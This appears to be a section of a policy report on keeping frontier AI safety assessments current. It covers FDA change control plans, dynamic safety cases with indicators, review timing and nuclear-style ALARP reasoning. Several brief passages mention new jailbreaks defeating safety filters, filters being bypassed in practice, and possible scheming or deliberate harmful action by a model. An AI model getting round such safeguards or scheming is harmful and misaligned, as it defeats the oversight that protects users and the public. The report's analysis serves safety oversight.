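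A fixed numerical threshold would not solve the problem. Anthropic used to repeat its full tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of fine-tuning (Future of Life Institute, 2025). These thresholds are clear, but a short round of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without reaching either. A threshold low enough to catch every such change would also catch many harmless ones, and reviewers might then spend most of their time on paperwork. The developer has the test results and knows what it changed, so it is usually best placed to make the first judgement about whether a change requires a new assessment.

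Vague duties can be unfair to developers as well. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final act created an office that can make rules to implement it. The office could publish examples of substantial changes and revise them as the technology develops, which would be quicker than amending the statute.

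Leaving the first decision to developers is reasonable if someone else can check it. Developers could record every change they considered minor, along with the tests behind each decision, and show the record to a regulator or auditor. An Illinois auditor could then check whether a year of minor changes together added up to a substantial one. For some high-risk systems, the AI Act instead allows developers to specify certain changes in advance, which the next section covers.

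## Changes approved in advance and continuously updated safety cases

A developer has at least two ways to avoid repeating a full review after every change. It can agree in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them, as some makers of AI medical devices do in the United States. It can also tie each part of its safety case to a measurement, so that people know which part to reassess when a result gets worse. Researchers call this a dynamic safety case.

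### The three parts of a change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The manufacturer generally has to send the FDA a new submission before making a significant change. This works for a hip implant, but the maker of diagnostic software may want to retrain it whenever more scans become available.

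In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, and in 2022 Congress gave it a legal basis. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell a medical device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without asking again. The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance is not binding.

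A plan has three parts, which the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) calls "interlocking":

- a description of the planned changes and of how the device should perform after them
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a particular test. The protocol should cover the data, the retraining, the performance tests, and how the manufacturer will update devices and tell users. The manufacturer should also say how often it expects to make changes, and whether all devices will change in the same way or some will adapt to particular hospitals. The FDA will consider plans in which software makes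 changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates.

The FDA authorises a plan only if it is satisfied with every change in it. Otherwise, it may authorise the device alone. The manufacturer justifies each change in advance, sometimes before collecting the data for it, whereas a British nuclear operator justifies each modification when it wants to make it.

### What may change without a new submission

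The FDA explains the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices. Four of them show how narrow the permission is:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that warns when an intensive care patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | Advertising a new ability to predict instability before it begins |
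| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a stated standard | Using heat-sensing cameras, or offering a version to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients on whom there was too little data | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

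In the ventilator example, the manufacturer had planned the change but could not follow its protocol, so the permission did not apply. A manufacturer that releases such a change anyway risks having its devices seized. It also cannot easily rewrite the protocol to suit a disappointing result, because the FDA expects that changing an authorised plan will generally require a new submission.

The plan for the patient monitor compares each retrained version with the original device rather than the last update, so small losses cannot add up. American law has a similar protection for later devices. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer of the new device must compare it with the version the FDA cleared, not a version later changed under the plan.

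### A lung scanner's second version

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version, which the FDA authorised in 2024, used only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a full breath.

IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, developed the second version under its change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software rules out.

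| | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The new version also had to be "non-inferior" to the old one, with a margin of ten percentage points. The researchers had to be confident that version 2's true performance was no more than ten points below version 1's, so a measured score within ten points was not enough. Version 2 met this requirement, since both confidence intervals for the difference lie well above −10.

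Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 people with the disease and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217. Version 1 identified 34 and correctly ruled it out in 188. Both intervals include zero, so the improvement could be due to chance. The plan required only that the update meet the minimums and not be much worse than version 1, so the update did not have to show an improvement.

Ten points is a generous margin for software that finds about four in ten cases. An update that lowered true sensitivity from 41% to 32% would be within the margin and above the minimum, yet the software would find over a fifth fewer cases. A test on 300 people probably could not show with enough confidence that such an update was acceptable, but a much larger test could.

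Using the same patients for both versions made the comparison fair. But the patients' records were collected between 2005 and 2018, so the test could not show whether Fibresolve still suited today's patients and scanners. Both versions also found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good. In a periodic safety review, a nuclear operator would have to consider whether it could reasonably improve a result like that, whereas IMVARIA's limits only required it to avoid making performance much worse.

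The company kept version 1 of Fibresolve as a fallback for when a patient's lung capacity measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. The version with the original authorisation therefore still works, which would help if the company ever needed to withdraw the update. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider whether they need a plan for returning devices to a previous version.

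### How many manufacturers use the plans

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found change control plans for only 43 of them (5.4%). The researchers called this a missed opportunity but could not identify what was holding manufacturers back.

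Other researchers have counted more plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 AI devices from 2024 (16.7%). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports another 22 in 2025, counting only radiology. That makes at least 50 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the researchers must have used different definitions or records. The FDA's database also disagreed with the device's own public summary for nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

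The radiology study also found that none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of performance, or how far performance would have to fall before the manufacturer retrained the software. Manufacturers may have included these details in the confidential versions of their plans. An outsider can therefore often learn what a manufacturer intends to change, but not what evidence would lead it to make the change.

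### Europe's rule for planned changes

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. The provider must assess whether the system complies with the Act before putting it on the market, and again after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) does not count a change as substantial if the provider specified it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

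The European permission is easier to obtain than the American one because providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, whereas the FDA has to authorise a manufacturer's plan. The article does not cover general-purpose models as such, which fall under the separate duties described in the previous section.

A company might still build a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model and plan changes to the tool under Article 43(4). Its plan could fail if the supplier then changed the model without notice, so the company would need a contract that let it keep using one model version until it had tested the next. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives updates outside the system owner's control as one reason traditional safety cases do not suit AI.

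### Planning for abilities nobody has listed

The American experience provides little direct evidence about general-purpose models. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, apparently none of which used generative AI.

The FDA's patient monitor example shows the main difficulty. The manufacturer retrained the software to detect instability better, and noticed that the software could now predict instability too. The manufacturer needed a new submission because it wanted to advertise the new ability. Users of a general-purpose model can discover and use a new ability whether or not the developer advertises it. Lee and colleagues write that the capabilities of modern AI systems are "discovered after training rather than defined before it". A developer could not plan for a capability it had not yet discovered, or choose the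 right test for it.

Greater accuracy in Fibresolve generally makes patients safer, but a general-purpose model that gets better at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The FDA allows planned changes that maintain or improve a device's safety or effectiveness. In a general-purpose model, an improvement in effectiveness could itself create a new hazard.

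A plan that links each change to its own test would also have to include tests of the finished model, because changes that pass separately can still combine badly, as they did in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update.

Plans could work better for safeguards, because a developer can usually state what a safeguard is supposed to do. Suppose a developer wants to retrain its filter for dangerous biology questions every month, using the latest jailbreaks. Its plan could require each new filter to:

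- block at least 99% of a hidden set of dangerous requests
- wrongly block no more than 1% of harmless ones
- block at least 98% of the requests in each language the product supports.

A filter that met all three conditions could replace the old one immediately. If a new filter blocked 99.4% overall but only 91% in Portuguese, the developer would have to keep the old filter or go through a full assessment. Someone would have to add new jailbreaks to the hidden set, or the filter could keep passing while its protection in real use got worse.

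A developer could also plan small updates to the model itself, provided its scores on a list of dangerous skills stayed below fixed limits. This would restrict known dangers without requiring the developer to predict everything an update might do. The approach would not work for a more capable successor, because the developer would be using an old list of skills to judge a model built to do new things.

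### From fixed arguments to dynamic ones

A change control plan applies to changes the developer chooses to make. It helps little when users find a new jailbreak or start using an unchanged model differently. Dynamic safety cases are meant to deal with these changes too.

Engineers had struggled to keep safety cases current long before anyone applied them to advanced AI. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect" in which one change leads to others, because requirements, arguments, evidence and designs depend on one another. For example, replacing a brake sensor may affect the claimed stopping distance, which may affect the maximum speed, which may affect the whole argument about collisions. Finding every statement that needs to change is hard in a long, badly organised document.

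Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed a method for managing safety proactively throughout a system's life, with an example from aviation. A later paper, *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment*, explains that the aim is to check during operation whether design-stage assumptions still hold. It combines the method with modular safety cases, made of separate but connected parts, to make frequent changes easier to manage.

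A sound safety argument can become unsound when the system or its surroundings change, and Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) note in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a talk about their work for NASA, that systems typically do change in operation. They also summarise the traditional view, which is that a safety case should rarely change and that if engineers have to update the argument once the system is in use, it was invalid from the start. This view has some merit, since it discourages a company from rewriting its argument whenever the evidence goes against it.

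In December 2024, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* applied the method to advanced AI, using cyberattacks as an example. Lee and colleagues have since built on two of the ideas involved, a management system for dynamic safety cases and "checkable" safety arguments.

### How a measurement reopens a claim

A dynamic safety case requires claims that a measurement could contradict. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a claim from an earlier AI safety case template that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Nobody could check this directly, because no set of tests covers every possible attack. A developer could instead make narrower claims and give each a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit beyond which the claim no longer has enough support.

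Suppose a developer argues that its model will not enable serious cyberattacks, and uses these claims and indicators:

| Claim | Indicator | Limit | Result in March | Result in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot break into well-defended networks by itself | Simulated attacks it completes | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Its filters stop people from using it for attacks | Dangerous test requests that get through | 1% | 0.4% | 6% |
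| Staff would notice misuse quickly | Longest time to detect a practice attack | 24 hours | 7 hours | 9 hours |

The process then has five steps:

1. The developer records which claims depend on one another, which evidence supports them, and which model version the evidence concerns. It does this in a form that software can check.
2. It measures each indicator at a suitable interval. It might test the filters every day but run the simulated attacks only when the model or its tools change.
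3. Software compares each result with its limit. In June, after someone publishes a new jailbreak, 6% of dangerous requests get through, so the software flags the claim about filters.
4. The software follows the recorded links to find every other claim that depends on the filters.
5. People decide what to do. They might improve the filters, restrict access to the model, or show that the rest of the argument is strong enough without them.

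The effect on the main conclusion depends on how the developer combined its claims about the model's inability and its filters. If it argued that either claim is enough for safety, the inability claim still supports the conclusion in June. If it argued that safety requires both, the conclusion has lost its support, and the developer should act before completing a new analysis.

The model's weights in this example did not change between March and June, so a rule that required a review only after an update would have missed the problem. The indicator revealed it as soon as the developer added the new jailbreak to its tests, and the developer had to reconsider only the parts of the safety case that depended on the filters.

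The developer might be tempted to raise the limit on dangerous requests from 1% to 7% instead of repairing the filters. A change control plan could prevent this if an outside body had to approve the limits and any change to them.

### Evidence, false alarms and common standards

A developer that measures more things will also get more false alarms. Suppose it checks 20 independent indicators every week, and each has a 1% chance of crossing its limit by accident. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is

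1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

The developer could expect about ten false alarms a year. That may be manageable, but 500 indicators would produce about 260, or five a week. Staff who investigated that many might start to dismiss real alarms. Looser limits would reduce the number of false alarms, but the developer would learn of real problems later.

Software can collect the evidence, but people still have to judge what it means. Lee and colleagues propose a "builder" that updates the safety case automatically after each round of design or testing, a "validator" that government bodies or accredited reviewers use to check it, and a "registry" that stores approved versions. The builder could produce updates every day, but if reviewers needed three weeks for each one, the approved version would usually be out of date. The same delay affected the outside review of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

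Developers also lack a common vocabulary. Lee and colleagues point out that two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim", so nobody can reliably compare their safety cases. One company might mean that its model resists jailbreaks, and another that its model still works when users misspell words. The researchers offer standard types of claim, argument and evidence, with templates for combining them, and demonstrate these on an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. This is a useful start, but one example outside frontier AI cannot show that the method would work for a model with millions of users.

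Some claims have no reliable standard to measure against. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI systems replace people or older software whose safety nobody formally certified. For example, the developer of the tender system could track how often it agreed with human evaluators, but a high score would not be reassuring if those evaluators were biased. This kind of indicator can show that the new system is no worse than the old one, which is weaker than showing that it is safe.

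### The decisions made before release

Habli, one of the three researchers who proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015, makes a broader criticism of frontier AI safety cases with Feakins and Morgan. In established safety industries, a safety case covers a system from early development to retirement. Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI researchers have concentrated on the decision to release a model, so the argument for safety is essentially that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong.

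They compare this with aircraft engines. An engine manufacturer tests its engines, but its claim that they are safe also rests on the engineering decisions it made to prevent failures. An AI developer could similarly explain how it chose its training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to follow.

The criticism is persuasive, though Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the work they criticise mentions the rest of a model's life. The same criticism applies to dynamic safety cases if developers use them only after release. The cyber indicators above might reveal that a filter had stopped working, but not whether the developer should have trained the model on so much information about hacking.

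Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for different stages, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. This concern applies to OpenAI's proposed documents for reinforcement learning. But the engineers who used modular safety cases found that dividing the work makes frequent updates easier. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the parts separate but make somebody responsible for the argument that connects them. Otherwise the training team might assume that filters will catch any dangerous knowledge, while the filter team assumes that the model has none.

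### What the indicators do not measure

An indicator can only reveal a problem that affects what it measures. An indicator based on users' approval, for example, might have improved as GPT-4o became more flattering. Anthropic could have measured how often its biological weapons filters blocked dangerous requests and got excellent results while contractors' conversations bypassed the filters.

This is a serious limitation, but a fixed safety case has the same blind spots and gives no warning even of the dangers its authors foresaw. Indicators do more harm than good only if the developer treats normal readings as proof that nothing is wrong. ONR guards against a similar mistake by expecting nuclear operators to carry out a full review every ten years, even when they review their plants continuously.

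Developers can reduce the problem by also counting incidents whose causes were missing from the safety case. Suppose a developer investigates 12 serious incidents in three months, and its safety case had included the causes of 11. The twelfth is a reason to search for other missing hazards, even if every indicator is within its limit. But the count includes only incidents that someone notices and reports, so it cannot warn the developer before the first harm occurs.

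## Timing, cost and standards: testing the review cycle on short-lived models

Periodic review suits a reactor partly because the reactor lasts so long. It changes slowly compared with the time a review takes, improvements have years to repay their cost, and the standards for judging it also last for years. But a developer may replace an AI model within months. Simple arithmetic helps to show which of the resulting problems are easier to solve.

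### How far out of date a finished review is

Let *R* be the time from a review's cut-off date to the decision, and *C* the usual time between significant changes to whatever is under review. On average, the number of changes the review has missed by the time of the decision is

*R* / *C*.

Under its indicative timetable, ONR makes its decision on a nuclear plant about a year after the operator submits its review. If the plant changes significantly about once in a ten-year cycle, the ratio of decision time to time between changes is about 0.1.

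The outside reviewers of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked for three months, or 13 weeks. One possible measure of *C* for AI is how long a model remains the most capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a capabilities index and puts the median time at the top at about seven weeks. The ratio is then 13/7, or about 1.9, so a three-month review would be nearly two changes behind when it ended.

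If changes came at random times, the chance of none during a review would be *e*^(−*R*/*C*), or about 90% for the nuclear review and 16% for the AI one.

The nuclear figure looks better than it should because reviewers have to stop collecting evidence some time before the operator submits the review. Counting from the completed plan, three years before the decision, gives a ratio of 0.3. The ratio also relies on an assumed ten years between changes, which does not hold for every hazard. At Hunterston B, for example, the cracking passed its limit 13 months after ONR accepted the station's PSR.

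The AI figure has a different weakness, because losing the lead is only a proxy for a model changing. A model can lose first place without changing, because a rival releases a better one. A developer can also change a model several times while it leads, or replace its filters, which an index of capabilities does not measure. The updates to GPT-4o are a more direct guide. They came about every ten weeks, which gives a ratio of 1.3. On either measure, a model would typically change at least once during a three-month review.

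A review also has to last until the next one replaces it. If decisions come at intervals of *I*, the evidence is *R* + *I* old just before the next decision. By then, the evidence for the nuclear plant has missed (1 + 10)/10 = 1.1 changes. For an AI model with a 13-week review every six months, the figure is (13 + 26)/7, or about 5.6. Cutting the review to three weeks would only reduce this to about 4.1, so a developer would need to hold reviews more often as well as finish them faster.

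### Faster reviews and slower changes

A developer can shorten *R* by reviewing only what has changed since the last version, or lengthen *C* by pausing changes until the review is over.

| | *R* | *C* | *R*/*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, from submission | 1 year | 10 years | 0.1 |
| PSR, from completed plan | 3 years | 10 years | 0.3 |
| Full AI review, using time in the lead | 13 weeks | 7 weeks | 1.9 |
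| Full AI review, using GPT-4o's updates | 13 weeks | 10 weeks | 1.3 |
| Review of differences only | 3 weeks | 7 weeks | 0.4 |
| Full AI review, with changes paused | 13 weeks | 13 weeks or more | 1 or less |

Three weeks for a review of differences is a guess based on how quickly the Gemini reviewers might have finished if they had worked full-time. Such a review works only if the change does not affect the rest of the safety case. If each review had a 2% chance of missing an important effect, the chance of at least one miss in ten reviews would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The developer would therefore still need occasional full reviews, and should compare the current model with the last fully reviewed version.

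Pausing is more reliable, because the next change comes only after the decision. The developer can keep working on its next version during the review, so pausing delays releases but not research. But if it held one 13-week review after another, it could release about four changes a year instead of seven. It would probably release improvements in batches, which would make their combined effects harder to judge.

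A pause could also delay repairs. ONR does not want nuclear operators to hold back obviously beneficial improvements while they plan a larger programme, and an AI developer would need a similar exception for urgent fixes. Even with a pause, someone could discover a new jailbreak during the review.

Different parts of a safety case also change at different speeds. At sites with several nuclear facilities, ONR lets the operator spread the reviews over a rolling programme, as long as each facility has one within ten years. The operator can separately review the company itself or shared equipment such as power supplies, but must still show that its reviews cover safety across the whole site.

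An AI developer could divide its work in the same way. Suppose it significantly changes its protection against theft of the weights only once every two years. A 13-week review of that protection would have a ratio of 13/104, or about 0.13, close to the nuclear figure. A review this slow might also suit the company's staffing and emergency procedures, even if it were far too slow for the model's test scores.

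### The same safeguard over ten years and over six months

Take an invented safeguard that costs £5 million and reduces the yearly chance of a £10 billion accident by 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Its benefit is £10 billion × 0.00005 = £500,000 a year. Ignoring any discount for benefits that come later, the comparison is:

| | In use for ten years | In use for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £5 million | £5 million |
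| Benefit | £5 million | £250,000 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 1 | 20 |

With a disproportion factor of ten, ALARP requires the developer to adopt the safeguard if the model will be in service for ten years, but lets the developer refuse it if the model will be in service for only six months, even though the model is just as dangerous on any given day.

More generally, if *k* is the disproportion factor, the safeguard is compulsory when the model will stay in use for longer than

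cost / (*k* × yearly benefit).

| Disproportion factor | Use beyond which the safeguard is compulsory |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years |
| 3 | 3 years 4 months |
| 10 | 1 year |
| 20 | 6 months |

Ten is the upper end of the range that John Locke suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) treats it as a starting point for high risks but not a ceiling. ONR notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider. Under ONR's policy, an operator should be allowed to refuse an improvement to a risk above a basic safety level only if the disproportion is very high. A factor above 20 would make the invented safeguard compulsory even for the six-month model.

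The factor may change. According to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wanted the legal test to be what is proportionate, after considering several aspects of the risk, instead of what is grossly disproportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation*, the government's response to the taskforce, ministers said they would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. They planned to consult by summer 2026 and finish by the end of the year, and said any change must maintain the protection of workers and the public. In August 2026, 39 Essex Chambers judged that ONR's changes so far did not amount to a "radical reset" of licensing, and that many of the more significant changes were still to come.

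A lower factor would make it easier to reject safeguards for short-lived models. If the new definition amounted to a factor of two, the hypothetical safeguard would be required only for models used for more than five years.

Lost profit can also change the answer, because ONR lets an operator count it as a cost. Suppose fitting the safeguard delayed the model's release by two weeks and the model would have earned £50 million a week. The total cost would be £105 million, or 21 times the benefit over ten years, so the developer could refuse the safeguard in both cases. The more profitable the model, the easier it would be to refuse any safeguard that delayed it. But the developer could count only the delay that the safeguard added. If it could fit the safeguard while waiting for test results anyway, the cost would go back to £5 million.

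### When a short life is a good reason

ONR has dealt with similar arguments from nuclear operators. In its ALARP guide, ONR discusses "time at risk" in three situations:

| Situation | What ONR accepts |
|---|---|
| A temporary increase in risk, for example during maintenance | Not generally a justification based only on its short duration |
| An old facility near the end of its life | Sometimes, a decision not to make an improvement |
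| Decommissioning | A temporary increase that removes a larger long-term hazard, but typically not delay justified only by discounting future costs or by the time at risk |

The second situation most closely resembles that of an AI model its developer will soon replace. ONR expects the facility's remaining life to be short compared with its design life, and its risks to be below the basic safety levels. The operator must monitor the facility carefully and update its ALARP argument with current data and standards. The closing date must also be "irrevocably fixed", typically no more than ten years away.

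A new model would not meet the first of these conditions, because on the day of its release its whole intended life, however short, is still ahead. ONR's concession is for operators who would have to alter an ageing plant shortly before closing it, whereas an AI developer can choose safeguards before anyone uses the model.

A model's closing date can also be uncertain, because replacing a model does not always end its use. When OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, it put an earlier version back into service. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot end their use at all. To rely on a model's short life, a developer would have to commit to a date for switching it off and give up the right to extend that date.

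ONR also considers how risk changes over time, rather than judging a short period in isolation. For projects that last many years, it expects operators to assess the risks over the whole period. For AI, this suggests that developers should consider how long they will keep offering models with the same danger, which would matter much more than the life of any one model.

### Counting the successors

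Suppose the developer offers 20 equally dangerous models over ten years, each for six months. If the safeguard works on all of them at no further cost, the developer pays £5 million for a total benefit of £5 million. The cost is then equal to the benefit instead of 20 times as large, so the safeguard becomes compulsory again.

The result depends on how much of the cost the developer has to pay again for each successor. If adapting the safeguard costs £1 million for each of the 19 successors, the total is £24 million, or 4.8 times the benefit, and the safeguard is still compulsory. It stops being compulsory above about £2.4 million per successor. If the developer has to spend the full £5 million on every model, the total is £100 million, or 20 times the benefit, which is the same ratio as for a single model.

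A filter that checks a model's answers might need little adaptation for the next model, while a monitoring tool built around one model's internal workings might need to be rebuilt. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer reusable safeguards if they expect to replace their models often.

The developer does not have to predict its next 19 models. If it can reuse the safeguard at no cost, then at a factor of ten the safeguard becomes compulsory when it will be used for more than one year, which is the case once the developer expects to release a third model. Later models could be less dangerous, which would weaken the case for the safeguard, but they could also be more capable and make the accident more likely.

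This calculation should cover only the developer's own models. ONR does not let an operator count risks or costs outside its own undertaking. It accepts a combined argument about neighbouring sites' shared costs only if one company owns the sites. Under the same rule, a developer could not refuse a safeguard by arguing that it would lose customers to a less careful rival.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) first decides whether an operator has met its duty, without regard to effects elsewhere. It may then separately consider that stopping work at one site could increase the risk at another. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause, but it made the judgement about its rivals itself. Under ONR's method, the company would justify its own safeguards and the regulator would decide how much weight to give the competition.

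Short model lives also favour safeguards that developers can introduce quickly. ONR recognises that a small reduction in risk now can be better overall than a larger one years later. Suppose the safeguard worth £500,000 a year takes four months to build. It would protect a six-month model for only its last two months, a benefit of about £83,000. A simpler filter worth £200,000 a year, ready after a week, would provide a benefit of about £96,000 over the same model's life. The developer could use the filter first and have the better safeguard ready for the next model.

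### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations depend on the reduction of 0.00005 in the yearly chance of an accident, which nobody could measure for a real AI model. If a developer ran 300 similar models for a year without an accident, it could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance was below about 1%, which is 200 times that reduction.

ONR recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing the uncertain figures to see whether the answer changes. If the safeguard might be ten times more or less effective than the developer thinks, the ratios of cost to benefit are:

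| Reduction in yearly chance | Over six months | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.00005 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 2 | 0.1 |

With a factor of ten, the ten-year answer barely changes. The safeguard is compulsory in every row except the top one, where it is exactly at the limit. Over six months, the developer could refuse it in the first two rows but not in the third. Someone who wanted to avoid the expense could choose a convenient estimate, and a reviewer would have little evidence to dispute it.

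A more basic objection is that some AI dangers involve deliberate action, by a criminal or possibly by the model itself. ONR does not use its risk framework for decisions about nuclear security, because the actions of an "intelligent adversary" are hard to estimate numerically. Instead, it qualitatively assesses the threat, the attractiveness and vulnerability of the targets, and the possible consequences. A safeguard against people seeking help with biological weapons is more like a security measure than a backup pump. An attacker blocked by one filter will try another route, so last year's success rate may not predict next year's.

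Deliberately pessimistic figures do not always solve the problem. ONR warns that very cautious assumptions about severe accidents can make every further improvement look useless. For example, a developer that assumed determined criminals would get past any filter would calculate that a better filter had no benefit. In such cases, ONR considers realistic estimates more useful, together with checks for small changes that would make the consequences much worse.

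These objections are reasons not to rely on a cost-benefit calculation, but the duty to reduce risk does not depend on one. ONR reduces the ALARP test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't it? Most operators can answer these without a cost-benefit calculation, and ONR does not let them use one to justify an intolerable risk. Meeting the ALARP duty does not make a risk acceptable. Even if a developer showed that the £5 million safeguard was not worth fitting to a six-month model, the right decision might still be not to release the model.

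The calculation can help expose assumptions. A developer that refused the safeguard would have to state how long it expected to use the model, whether it could spread the cost over successor models, and what disproportion factor it had applied. A reviewer can challenge all three without knowing the chance of an accident.

### Standards that last longer than the review

Nuclear reviewers compare a plant with standards that usually stay the same during a review. ONR's safety assessment principles, now under revision, date from 2014. ONR plans to revisit its June 2026 guide to safety cases after five years and its ALARP guide after a little over three.

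People still disagree about these standards. In *Building our nuclear nation*, ministers call ONR's target for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, 0.02 millisieverts, overly conservative, because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. They promise an expert panel to define more clearly what counts as a tolerable risk in the nuclear industry. But both sides use the same unit, and an operator can measure or calculate the dose under either target.

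AI reviewers have no comparable unit of danger. One of the best-known measures of ability is METR's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

Tests of this kind become less informative as models approach the upper end of the tests' range. If a set contains only ten very long tasks and a model completes eight, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Two models could get the same result even though one was much more capable.

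How much this matters depends on the limit in the safety case. If a developer promised to reassess its model at a time horizon of eight hours, METR's tasks could show that the model had passed that limit, but they could not reliably show whether it was above or below a limit of 40 hours. A developer should therefore set its review triggers within the range that existing tests can measure.

Longer tasks would raise the limit of what the tests can measure, but they take a lot of work to prepare. If three people each attempted twenty 100-hour tasks, they would need 6,000 hours in total, or more than three years' work for one person. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, the test tasks would need to be eight times as long by the end of the year as at the start.

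A new set of tasks also makes it harder to compare models over time. A model might score higher than its predecessor because it is more capable or because the tasks are different. Developers can solve this by keeping the old weights and running both models on the new tasks. Nuclear reviewers, by contrast, cannot inspect a reactor as it was ten years earlier.

Even a perfect measure of time horizon would not be a safety standard. A model that can do a week's programming could be harmless in one product and dangerous in another, depending on its tools and safeguards. Someone would still have to decide how much protection each level of ability requires. Developers currently make most of these decisions themselves, and Google DeepMind changed its thresholds between two models a few months apart.

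### What reviewers can find without a settled standard

A review can expose missing evidence even without an agreed limit to judge against. The outside reviewers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such limit for scheming, but they could see that Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm. METR likewise found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research. In both cases, the reviewers mainly compared the developer's claims with its own evidence.

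Nuclear regulation also covers new technology that has no settled standards. ONR considers established good practice less helpful in novel circumstances, and usually treats it only as a starting point. The operator then has to provide a more detailed argument from first principles. Under the same approach, an AI developer would still face a review where no standard exists, and the lack of one would be a reason to ask for more evidence.

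Reviewers could record the same gap at every review without anyone acting on it. ONR lists related faults among the symptoms of a poor safety case, including weak arguments that play down uncertainty, expert judgement that hasn't been properly challenged, and easily fixed shortfalls that the operator has deferred to a future plan with no clear dates. A finding that "no reliable test exists" should therefore come with a deadline for finding better evidence and a restriction until then.

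When there is uncertainty, ONR usually expects operators to make assumptions that err on the side of safety and to consider research or better data that would reduce the uncertainty. In the 40-hour example, the developer would have to treat any model that went beyond the tests' reliable range as if it had exceeded 40 hours. Some models would then be restricted unnecessarily, but the developer could lift those restrictions by paying for longer tests. This would give it a commercial reason to produce the evidence that the reviewers lacked.
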